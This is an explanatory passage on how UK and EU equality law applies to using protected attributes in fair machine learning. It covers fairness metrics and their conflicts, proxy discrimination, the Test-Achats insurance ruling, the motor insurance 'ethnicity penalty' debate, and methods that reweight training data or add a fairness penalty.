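# Anti-discrimination law and the use of protected attributes in fair machine learning

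## What do equality law and fairness in machine learning each ask for?

Banks, employers and public bodies use machine learning to make or support decisions about people. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to predict new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its predictions can be worse for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another, and researchers in fair machine learning look for ways to measure and correct such differences. Anti-discrimination law, which lawyers in Britain usually call equality law, is a much older field. It restricts treating people differently because of traits such as race, sex or religion, known as protected characteristics. The record of such a characteristic in a dataset is called a protected attribute. Most methods for correcting a model need that record, but equality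 law restricts acting on it, and data protection law restricts keeping several kinds of it.

Suppose a lender suspects that its credit model rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority. It cannot check, because it has never asked applicants for their ethnicity. It could start asking, but its lawyers are nervous about holding such data. If a check confirmed the suspicion, the obvious fix would be to adjust minority applicants' scores, but that means treating people differently by ethnicity, which looks very much like what equality law forbids.

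This lender is invented, but its position was common among the financial firms that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, interviewed for its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020). Firms commonly kept protected attributes out of their decision algorithms because using them was likely to be unlawful or discriminatory. As a result, they had little ability to see how their decisions affected different groups. One major bank knew its customers' sex, age and postcode, so it could test for bias by sex and by age. Insurers were reluctant to collect sensitive information in case customers thought the company would use it against them. The Centre could not establish how much algorithmic bias there was in financial services, partly because nobody had the data. The interviews are now six years old, and practice may have changed.

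The lender has two legal questions to answer. The treatment question is whether the law allows it to use the protected attribute to correct its model, which is mainly a matter of equality law. The data question is whether the law allows it to collect the attribute and keep it for testing or correction. This is mostly a matter of data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law of which the UK keeps its own version. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data such as ethnicity, religion and health, but not to sex or age as such. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A bank that lawfully knows its customers' sex may still break the law by setting a lower cut-off score for women, and a lender planning a lawful correction may have no lawful way to get the data for it.

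### Who has protection, and where

The Equality Act 2010, the main anti-discrimination statute in Great Britain (Northern Ireland has its own legislation), lists nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. The Act applies to employers, landlords, public authorities and providers of goods and services, including lenders.

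Many kinds of unfairness fall outside that list. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of an algorithm that rejects a loan applicant for using an Android phone rather than an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair because it penalises applicants for how much they spent on a phone. But income and spending habits are not protected characteristics, so a rejected applicant would have to show that the rule also disadvantages a group the Act protects.

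EU equality law covers six grounds: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, and sexual orientation. It works through directives, which set minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. Protection varies considerably by ground and is widest for race. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, applies to work, education, social protection, healthcare, and goods and services including housing. For sex, one directive covers work and another, the Council's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), covers goods and services but excludes education and the content of media and advertising. The other four grounds are protected only in work and vocational training, under the Council's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the Employment Equality Directive.

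So EU law protects a borrower whom a bank in Lyon turns down because of ethnicity, but not one it turns down because of religion. French law may well protect both, since member states can go further than the directives. In July 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap, but it needs the agreement of every member state. The Council of the European Union's progress report on the *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025) recorded that three delegations still had general reservations after more than 17 years of discussion. The gap hardly arises in Great Britain, because the Equality Act covers services for every protected characteristic except marriage and civil partnership, though it covers age only for adults.

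The UK left the EU in 2020, but Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK and EU equality law evolved in parallel during the UK's membership and are still broadly the same. The Equality Act is an ordinary Act of Parliament, so it stayed in force. What changed is the authority of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law. Its judgments since the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts, though UK courts may take them into account, and since the start of 2024 EU law no longer takes precedence over UK legislation. At that point, ministers wrote into the Act several protections that had come from EU law. One of them, section 19A, lets a person outside a protected group claim for indirect discrimination (explained below) when a rule puts that person at substantively the same disadvantage as the group.

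### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and positive action

Under section 13 of the Act, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who refuses to let a flat to a couple because they are Black discriminates directly. The EU definition is nearly identical, and compares the person with somebody "in a comparable situation". Sargeant and Magnusson stress that no hostile motive is necessary, so a lender with good intentions can still discriminate directly. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, the definition also covers people treated less favourably because they are wrongly thought to have the characteristic, or because they associate with someone who has it.

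With few exceptions, no business reason can justify direct discrimination, even where the characteristic does predict risk or ability. Section 13 has two exceptions relevant to machine learning. An organisation may treat people differently by age if it can show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. And a person who is not disabled cannot claim direct disability discrimination merely because disabled people were treated better. The law on correcting a model therefore varies across the nine protected characteristics, and race, the characteristic at issue for the lender, is among those with strict rules.

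Indirect discrimination, in section 19, concerns rules that look neutral. A claimant must show that the organisation applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone, that it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with people who do not, and that the claimant suffers that disadvantage too. The organisation has a defence if the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of a police force that rejects applicants under 1.70 metres. The rule does not refer to sex but excludes a large majority of women, so the force has to justify it. The rule need not disadvantage every woman, and nobody has to prove why women are shorter.

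Section 19 covers every protected characteristic except pregnancy and maternity. Like section 13, it applies to each characteristic separately. Parliament passed section 14 to cover direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, but it has not come into force. A Black woman who is treated differently from both Black men and white women therefore still has to bring her claim under race or under sex.

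Equality law permits positive action. The EU directives allow member states to keep or adopt measures that "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to a protected characteristic, and sections 158 and 159 of the Equality Act give organisations in Great Britain a comparable freedom. For instance, an employer with very few managers from ethnic minorities might set up a mentoring scheme for ethnic minority staff. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counted 14 member states that offer training and mentoring for underrepresented groups. Strict conditions apply, and automatic preference for the disadvantaged group is in principle prohibited.

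### Two ideas of equality

These rules are based on two ideas that go back to Aristotle. Formal equality means treating like cases alike. Substantive equality means taking into account that people start from unequal positions, so the same rule can burden some much more than others. Weerts and colleagues connect the ban on direct discrimination with formal equality and note that legal writers often describe the ban on indirect discrimination as a guarantee of substantive equality. Positive action also aims at substantive equality, since its purpose under the directives is "full equality in practice".

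The bans on direct and indirect discrimination correspond only loosely to formal and substantive equality. An employer can keep a rule that disadvantages women if it can justify the rule, so the ban on indirect discrimination falls well short of guaranteeing equal results. Section 13, which bans direct discrimination, also makes an exception for treating disabled people better, which is a form of substantive equality.

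Formal equality points towards the lender using one model and one cut-off score for everybody, without considering ethnicity. Substantive equality points towards checking how the model affects minority applicants and changing it if the lender cannot justify the result. The treatment question is difficult because the lender owes both duties to the same applicants at once.

### How a model reaches a decision

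The lender's training data are its records of past loans, which show what it knew about each borrower at the time of application and whether the borrower repaid. The model learns to predict repayment, so repayment is the target variable Y, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults. For each new applicant, the model produces a score S, here an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and Ŷ = 1 denotes an approval.

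The threshold depends on how much money the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome. Sargeant and Magnusson use decision theory to describe the problem. The decision-maker wants to choose the action with the best expected payoff but does not know the true probabilities, so it uses the model's estimates. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender £300 and a default costs it £700. If S is the estimated probability of repayment, approving an applicant makes money on average when 300 × S is greater than 700 × (1 − S), that is, when S is above 0.7.

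Some decisions will be wrong. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among those who would default. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. The figures below are invented and assume the lender knows how every applicant would behave. A real lender learns this only about the people it lends to, so error rates are harder to measure than approval rates.

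| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 800 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 108 |
| Approved and would default | 60 | 24 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 66% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 82% |

### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's results between groups. Here, A is the protected attribute, a and b are two groups, and P(X | Z) is the probability of X among the cases where Z holds.

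Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, asks for equal selection rates in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The lender's model fails statistical parity because its approval rates are 78% and 66%. Sargeant and Magnusson define statistical parity using the model's average predictions and add that a common decision rule then gives equal decisions, but this need not be true when the rule is a threshold. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, and the other group splits evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are equal, yet a threshold of 0.7 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The formula above uses approvals because the decision is what matters to applicants.

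Equalised odds, in the wording of Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, requires "equal true positive and false positive error rates" across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model passes here because minority and majority applicants who would repay have the same 90% chance of approval, and applicants who would default have a 30% chance in both groups.

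Calibration is about what a score means. It asks that a given score go with the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. If we treat approval and refusal as a crude two-value score, the lender's model fails this criterion too, because 92% of approved majority applicants repay and only 82% of approved minority applicants do.

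The model passes one test and fails the other two because the groups' base rates differ. Let r be a group's base rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The group's approval rate is tr + f(1 − r), and the share of its approved applicants who repay is tr / (tr + f(1 − r)). If t and f are the same in both groups, with t larger than f and f above zero, both quantities rise with r. So if a lender equalises the error rates of such a model when base rates differ, the group with the higher base rate will have both a higher approval rate and a larger share of approved applicants who repay. Better engineering can remove only part of the conflict. If the lender approved no defaulters, every approved applicant in both groups would repay, but the approval rates would still differ, because each would equal tr.

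Somebody therefore has to choose between the metrics, and the choice depends on what they think of the gap between 80% and 60%. Equalised odds and calibration both judge a model's predictions against recorded repayment. If minority applicants default more often because employers have underpaid them for years, a model can satisfy either metric and still pass that disadvantage on. Demographic parity ignores repayment, which brings it nearer to substantive equality, but it means approving more people who will default or refusing more who would have paid. Weerts and colleagues warn practitioners that if they ask which value of which metric would satisfy a court, the answer will usually be some variation of "it depends".

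All three formulas contain A, the applicant's ethnicity. The lender knows whom it approved and will later learn which of those borrowers repaid, but it cannot calculate any of the three numbers until it records or estimates its applicants' ethnicity.

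## Does leaving out the protected attribute stop a model from discriminating?

The lender could respond by using a blind model, which does not receive the protected attribute, here ethnicity, as an input. The model would score applicants on income, existing debts, address and so on. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that financial firms commonly use blind models, and there are good reasons for doing so.

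A blind model is simple to check, because an auditor only has to read the list of inputs. Checking equalised odds takes outcome data and an argument about how large a gap is too large. Leaving ethnicity out also helps privacy, since a lender that never records it cannot leak it. A blind model also looks like equal treatment, since its score stays the same if we change an applicant's ethnicity and hold every input fixed. Weerts and colleagues describe the ban on direct discrimination as a rule that keeps protected characteristics out of decisions.

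Only the privacy argument requires the lender to go without ethnicity data. Otherwise, the lender could keep ethnicity in a separate file for testing and still run a model that doesn't use it.

Leaving out the protected attribute, though, gives less legal protection than many developers assume. Sargeant and Magnusson trace the advice to delete protected attributes to American law, where, in their account, the test is whether the attribute was an input. UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, and the test is whether the characteristic was the reason for less favourable treatment. They conclude that deleting the attribute does not prevent liability even for direct discrimination, because courts treat a few exact proxies, such as pregnancy for sex, as the characteristic itself. Indirect discrimination can occur whether or not the attribute is an input.

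### Why equal treatment can give unequal results

Let x stand for everything the model knows about an applicant. A blind model treats two people with the same x alike, whichever group they belong to. But a group's approval rate also depends on how common each x is in that group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group g) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | x) × P(x | group g), summed over every x

Blindness makes the first factor equal for all groups but does not change the second. If one group more often has the values of x that lead to refusal, its approval rate will be lower. Any input whose values differ between groups in this way is a proxy, meaning it carries information about the protected characteristic.

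In an invented example, groups A and B have 100 people each. In group A, 80 people live in the north and 20 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed. A lender's staff used to approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B in both areas. The lender now trains a blind model on those decisions, with area, a proxy for group, as the only input.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A residents | 80 | 20 |
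| Group B residents | 20 | 80 |
| Past approvals in group A | 48 | 12 |
| Past approvals in group B | 6 | 24 |
| Blind model's prediction | 54% | 36% |
| Decision with a cut-off of 50% | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone |

The model, which is not given group membership, approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. That gap of 60 percentage points is twice the gap when staff made the decisions knowing each person's group.

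The predictions explain only part of this disparity. They average 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B, a gap of only 10.8 points, because each area mixes the two groups. The cut-off widens the gap by turning an 18-point difference between areas into approval for one and refusal for the other. The same model would approve everybody with a cut-off of 30% and nobody with a cut-off of 55%. So nobody can tell how unequal the decisions will be from the list of inputs, or even from the predictions, without knowing the cut-off.

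Giving the model the group as a second input would make matters worse. The model would learn to predict 60% for everyone in group A and 30% for everyone in group B, so a lender using the same cut-off would approve all of A and none of B. The attribute helps only when the lender uses it to correct the model.

If the lender in this example also deleted area, the model would have no inputs left, so it would predict 45% for everyone and approve nobody. A real lender has other inputs, but many of those that differ between groups also help to predict repayment, so deleting them would make the predictions less accurate. The lender would also need to know its applicants' ethnicity to find out which inputs to delete.

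### Proxies made of many inputs

Area is an obvious input to suspect, but a group of inputs can carry the same information when none of them looks suspicious. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B shop at a particular supermarket. Someone who guesses a customer's group from this fact alone will be right 60% of the time. With 25 such facts, independent of one another within each group, guessing the group that most of them point to is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. Real inputs overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but commercial models can have a great many inputs. Insurance prices are based on hundreds of pieces of information, according to *What to do about discriminatory pricing?* (Cook and Mendes da Costa, 2023), a paper for the charity Citizens Advice.

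This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it and without the model predicting anyone's ethnicity. Training selects the combination of inputs that best predicts the target. If past outcomes differed by group among people who were otherwise alike, a combination that correlates with group membership will improve the predictions.

The target can carry discrimination too. In the area example, the model learned from staff decisions. If prejudice caused the difference between 60% and 30%, the model learned the effects of that prejudice without any prejudiced input. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that it is a mistake to assume data, predictive models or automated decisions are neutral until somebody adjusts them. In one of their examples, an employer bases each recruit's salary on their previous one, which treats men and women alike but carries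 any existing pay gap into the new job. The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive removes this proxy by barring employers from asking applicants about their pay history.

### The Test-Achats case

In insurance, EU law requires firms to leave out a protected attribute, sex. Insurers used to charge men and women different prices because, on average, they differ in lifespan and in the claims they make. The 2004 directive on sex equality in goods and services set out to end this. Article 5(1) said that in contracts made after 21 December 2007, the use of sex in calculating premiums and benefits must not lead to differences between individuals. Article 5(2) let a member state decide before that date to keep proportionate differences where sex was "a determining factor" in assessing risk, if accurate statistics supported them and the state published the data. The state had to review its decision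 after five years, but the directive set no date for the exemption to end.

Belgium used the exemption for life assurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 5(2) was valid. The Court of Justice answered in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011).

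The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, defended the exemption on statistical grounds. It argued that insurers use statistics to sort people into risk categories, and that men and women may not be in comparable situations if their levels of risk differ. Charging them different premiums would then mean treating different cases differently.

The Court did not dispute the statistics, but held that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the measure that draws the distinction. In insurance, the directive's purpose was unisex premiums, and lawmakers had described departures from that rule as "exemptions" in the preamble, so the directive rested on the premise that men and women were comparable. Lawmakers could introduce equality gradually, with transitional periods. But an exemption that could last indefinitely worked against the directive's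 objective and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between women and men. On 1 March 2011, the Court declared Article 5(2) invalid with effect from 21 December 2012.

Lawyers can read the ruling broadly or narrowly. A case note in the German Law Journal, *ECJ finally paves the way for unisex premiums and benefits in insurance*, takes the broad view that the Court regards sex-specific premiums as direct discrimination that cannot be justified. On a narrower reading, the exemption fell because it contradicted the rest of the directive, so the ruling has less bearing where lawmakers never set a unisex rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) lean towards the narrow reading. The Commission considered that the ruling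 did not affect pricing by age or disability. Nor, in its view, did the ruling affect occupational pensions, which fall under a different directive that allows unequal benefits when actuarial data justify them. The narrow reading fits the Court's reasoning better, since nearly every step depends on the purpose of this particular directive.

### What insurers could still do

The ruling affected every member state, which then included the UK, because all of them allowed insurers to price at least life insurance by sex. It applied only to new contracts, so a policy that renewed automatically on its old terms could keep its old price.

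The Test-Achats rule restricts how insurers treat individuals, but mostly doesn't stop them from collecting and using data on sex. According to the European Commission, insurers can still record and store customers' sex, use it to set reserves and monitor their mix of customers, and aim advertising at one sex. Sometimes they need it to interpret other information. A family history of breast cancer implies a different health risk for a woman than for a man, so a life or health insurer cannot assess it properly without knowing the applicant's sex.

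Insurers could also keep using factors correlated with sex if these were "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission said that a motor insurer could use engine size, for example, even if men statistically drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight.

That test is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a motor insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, whose claims cost it an average of £600 and £400 a year respectively. 70% of the men and 30% of the women drive cars with large engines, but engine size has no effect on claims once we know the driver's sex. If the insurer prices by engine size alone and charges just enough to cover its claims, it will charge £540 for a large engine and £460 for a small one. Men will then pay £516 on average and women £484. This £32 gap is smaller than the £200 difference in their claims, but it exists only because engine size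 is standing in for sex.

In practice, a powerful engine presumably adds some risk itself, so the surcharge would reflect both the engine and the driver's sex. To separate the two effects, the insurer has to compare men who drive powerful cars with men who drive less powerful ones, and do the same for women. It therefore needs to know its customers' sex to show that prices set without using sex pass the test.

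The figures are invented, but they illustrate the ruling's guarantee that a man and a woman with the same details on the form must get the same quote. Men and women may still pay different amounts on average, because they drive different cars and have different accident records. A gap between men's and women's average premiums in the UK after 2012 is therefore not evidence that insurers ignored the ruling, and a small gap is not evidence that proxies had no effect.

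### Car insurance and ethnicity in the UK

UK motor insurers neither price by ethnicity nor collect data on it. This goes further than the Test-Achats ruling, which stopped insurers from pricing by sex but not from asking about it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that one reason is customers' distrust. Firms and regulators who spoke to Cook and Mendes da Costa also cited concerns about reputation and data protection law.

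In March 2022 Citizens Advice, which gives free advice to the public, argued that people of colour were nevertheless paying an "ethnicity penalty". It had two kinds of evidence. The first came from about 18,000 people who sought help with debt in 2021 and reported what they spent on car insurance. People of colour paid £250 a year more on average, and the difference held after allowing for sex, age and income.

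Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory Pricing: One Year On*, repeated the analysis for the charity with 2022 data on about 15,000 clients and got nearly the same result, £864 against £616. Black clients paid most, at £910. The regression explained only about a fifth of the variation in what people spent, so it left out most of what drives the price. A third study, Citizens Advice's *Popping the Bonnet* (2024), put the difference at £307. None of the three included claims data, and people in debt are not typical motorists.

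The second kind of evidence came from 649 quotes that a consultancy requested for Citizens Advice in summer 2021. It used six invented customers in eight English postcodes and kept most details the same, including the car, the job and the absence of past claims. In postcodes where more than half the residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £280 a year higher than in the mostly white ones. Everyone in such a postcode pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity, but Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England live in these areas, compared with 2% of white people. This is the same pattern as the north and south in the earlier example, on a national scale. White residents of these areas might also have a claim, since section 19A covers people who suffer the same disadvantage as a protected group.

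The quotes are good evidence that area affects the price, because little else varied, but much weaker evidence of why it does. Citizens Advice, which called its research "exploratory", reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference, but eight postcodes are very few for testing four explanations.

James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers, quoted in LBC's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, replied that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if their other rating factors match. BBC Verify later ran its own mystery shopping, and the insurer Direct Line gave much the same answer in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. Insurers also said in that article that an area's claims history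 is a key factor in the price.

If the first part of this reply is true, the models do not use the protected attribute. As Hann and colleagues point out, that does not answer a complaint about indirect discrimination, so insurers would still have to justify their pricing. The claims history could justify it, but only if the higher prices match higher costs.

### The regulator's study

In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published a research note by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. It analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024, from insurers with 57% of the market. The insurers held no ethnicity data, so the FCA staff matched each policy's postcode to the 2021 census and used the share of minority residents in its neighbourhood, an area of 1,000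 to 3,000 people.

Average premiums rose with that share, and so did insurers' expected claims costs. The team then used a regression to compare premiums, controlling for each policy's expected claims cost, the driver's age group, whether the area was urban or rural, and features of the policy and the firm. The last column below shows how much higher the average premium remained than in an otherwise similar hypothetical area where every resident was white.

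| Area | Minority share of residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

In Luton the difference was almost £300 before these adjustments and £28, or about 4% of the premium, after them. Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, concluded that differences in risk between areas "overwhelmingly" explain the differences in price. Reynolds added in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the FCA does not know what causes the remainder and probably cannot find out. It might reflect overheads, motoring convictions that the insurers' cost estimates leave out, or extra caution where insurers have little data.

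This is far better evidence than the earlier surveys, but the main adjustment measures risk using the insurers' own estimate of what each policy will cost them. If an insurer's model overestimated claims in Luton by £50 and the premium rose to match, the regression would count that £50 as risk.

Barakov and colleagues knew this and compared expected with actual claims. The average overestimate in pounds was roughly constant across areas, apart from a slight rise in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares. When they left out policies with a recorded claims cost of zero, actual claims rose faster than expected claims as the minority share grew, which is the opposite of what overcharging would produce. Both results favour the insurers, but the actual claims cost was missing or zero for 53% of policies, and a zero could mean either no claim or an unrecorded one. The team therefore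 could not rerun the regression with actual costs, and they call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

So most of the raw gap probably reflects what claims cost, and the evidence for a large penalty unrelated to risk is now weak. But people in these areas still pay the higher premiums. In legal terms, an insurer can use the FCA's findings to help justify the disadvantage, but the findings do not show that there is none or explain why claims cost more. Citizens Advice argued in its 2022 report, quoted in *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs*, that discrimination in education, employment and housing affects many rating factors, and that these factors may each be legitimate but still add up to a worse result for people of colour.

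The dispute has since moved from measurement to remedies. Reynolds wants government and industry to bring down the cost of claims. Citizens Advice wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in July 2026, and Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026) summarises the letter. The charity acknowledged the FCA's finding that risk largely explains the differences, but regretted that no help had followed for people who face high premiums. It had not yet studied insurers' use of AI in detail, but feared that more personalised pricing would widen the differences.

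## Which fairness methods need the protected attribute, and at what stage?

A lender that knows its applicants' ethnicity can use it when testing a model, training one, or deciding on a new application. For testing and training, the lender needs only the ethnicity of past applicants, and a sample may be enough. To use ethnicity in live decisions, it needs the ethnicity of everyone who applies, including people who would rather not give it.

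| What the developer does | Testing | Training | Each live decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares results by group | Yes | No | No |
| Relabels, reweights or resamples the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds a fairness penalty or constraint to training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sets a different cut-off for each group | Yes | Only to choose the cut-offs | Yes |
| Prefers one group within a narrow band of scores | Yes | Only to choose the width of the band | Yes |
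| Changes what the model predicts | Yes | No | No |

Testing always requires the attribute, or at least an estimate of it like the one the FCA made from census data.

### Measuring results by group

Suppose the lender's model gives every applicant one of two scores, 0.8 or 0.4. The scores are calibrated, so in both groups 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, and 40% of those who score 0.4 would. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

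| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scoring 0.8 | 50 | 25 |
| Applicants scoring 0.4 | 50 | 75 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Approved | 50 | 25 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |

A good borrower has a 33% chance of refusal in group A and a 60% chance in group B, even though the model does not use group membership and a given score means the same thing in both groups. To discover this, the lender has to know which group each of the 200 people belongs to.

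Such comparisons are unreliable when a group is small. If a lender has only 25 applicants from a group and approves about half of them, the approval rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Ferrara warns that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed limit will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

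Measuring a gap between groups also doesn't identify its cause. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In one, the score draws partly on something like the language people speak at home, which is only a stand-in for race. In the other, it draws on income, which directly affects whether people repay. The outcomes, groups and scores have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no metric calculated from them can distinguish a proxy from a genuine cause.

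### Why calibration and equalised odds conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the lender usually cannot keep its scores calibrated and also treat good borrowers in both groups the same. They compared the groups' average scores. If a score satisfies equalised odds, the average for people who would repay is the same in both groups, and so is the average for people who would default. In the example, people who would repay average 0.67 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and people who would default average 0.50 in group A and 0.44 in group B.

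A short calculation explains why the gaps have to be there. Let r be a group's base rate, q the average score of its members who would repay, and u the average score of those who would default. When scores are calibrated in the strict sense, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

r = r × q + (1 − r) × u

which rearranges to

u / (1 − q) = r / (1 − r)

Both sides equal 1.5 for group A and 1 for group B. If q and u were the same in both groups, the left-hand sides would match, so the base rates would have to match too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where u is 0 and q is 1, so the left-hand side becomes 0/0 and the equation no longer restricts r. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to satisfying every condition only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

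For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from the earlier formula for the share of approved applicants who repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, arranged the same relation to give the false positive rate. With v for that share, and f and t for the false and true positive rates as before, it is:

f = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × t

This gives a false positive rate of 25% for group A (1.5 × 0.25 × 67%) and 10% for group B (1 × 0.25 × 40%). If a better model raised group B's true positive rate to 67% and v stayed at 80%, group B's false positive rate would be 17%, still below group A's.

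Chouldechova used the equation to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score whose high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

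The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues applies no matter how the developer produces the scores, so collecting the protected attribute does not remove the conflict between kinds of equality. Collecting it does let the lender see which kind its model lacks and, if the law allows, give up one kind to gain another.

### Changing the training data

A developer can intervene earliest by changing the training data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes several ways to do this and illustrates them with ten job applicants. The employer in the example hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points.

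Their most direct method changes the recorded outcomes. The developer trains a preliminary model to rank the applicants, then relabels the highest-ranked rejected woman as hired and the lowest-ranked hired man as rejected. The records now show three of the five women and three of the five men as hired. Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy as small as possible, but two of the ten records are now false.

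Reweighting leaves the records alone and changes how much each one counts. For a person of sex s with outcome c, the weight is

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

which is the share of such people we would expect if sex and hiring were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got a job, so the expected share of hired women is 30%. The actual share is 20%, which gives each hired woman a weight of 1.5. Hired men get a weight of 0.75, rejected women 0.67, and the one rejected man 2. The two hired women now count as three people, and so do the four hired men. Some training algorithms cannot handle weights, and for those the developer can copy some records and delete others to similar effect.

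All these methods use the attribute in training but not in live decisions. Kamiran and Calders knew that group-specific cut-offs could in theory do at least as well, but excluded them on the assumption that a decision-maker cannot use the attribute when deciding.

How well reweighting works depends on where the disparity comes from. In the earlier north–south example, staff approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B in both areas. After reweighting, both groups have an approval rate of 45% in both areas, so a blind model trained on these data would predict 45% for everybody. Area would no longer affect its predictions, because area mattered only as a stand-in for group.

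Reweighting would barely help the lender with two scores. If the lender retrained its model on reweighted data, the high score would fall from 0.80 to 0.79 and the low score would rise from 0.40 to 0.41, so the cut-off of 0.5 would select the same people. In this example, applicants with the same inputs are equally likely to repay in both groups, and the groups differ because fewer members of group B have the inputs that predict repayment. Reweighting can correct for different treatment of similar people, but it has little effect on a difference in the inputs themselves.

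### Adding a penalty to training

A developer can also change what the training process tries to achieve. Training normally looks for the settings w that make the average prediction error as small as possible. A fairness penalty adds the gap between the groups to the quantity that training minimises:

(1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, S(xᵢ; w)) + λ × |average score in group A − average score in group B|

Here n is the number of past applicants, xᵢ holds the inputs for applicant i, yᵢ is whether that applicant repaid, and "loss" measures how far the score was from yᵢ. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A fairness constraint is similar, but the developer sets a limit on the gap and then looks for the most accurate model within it. To aim for equalised odds, the developer would calculate one gap among people who repaid and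 another among people who defaulted.

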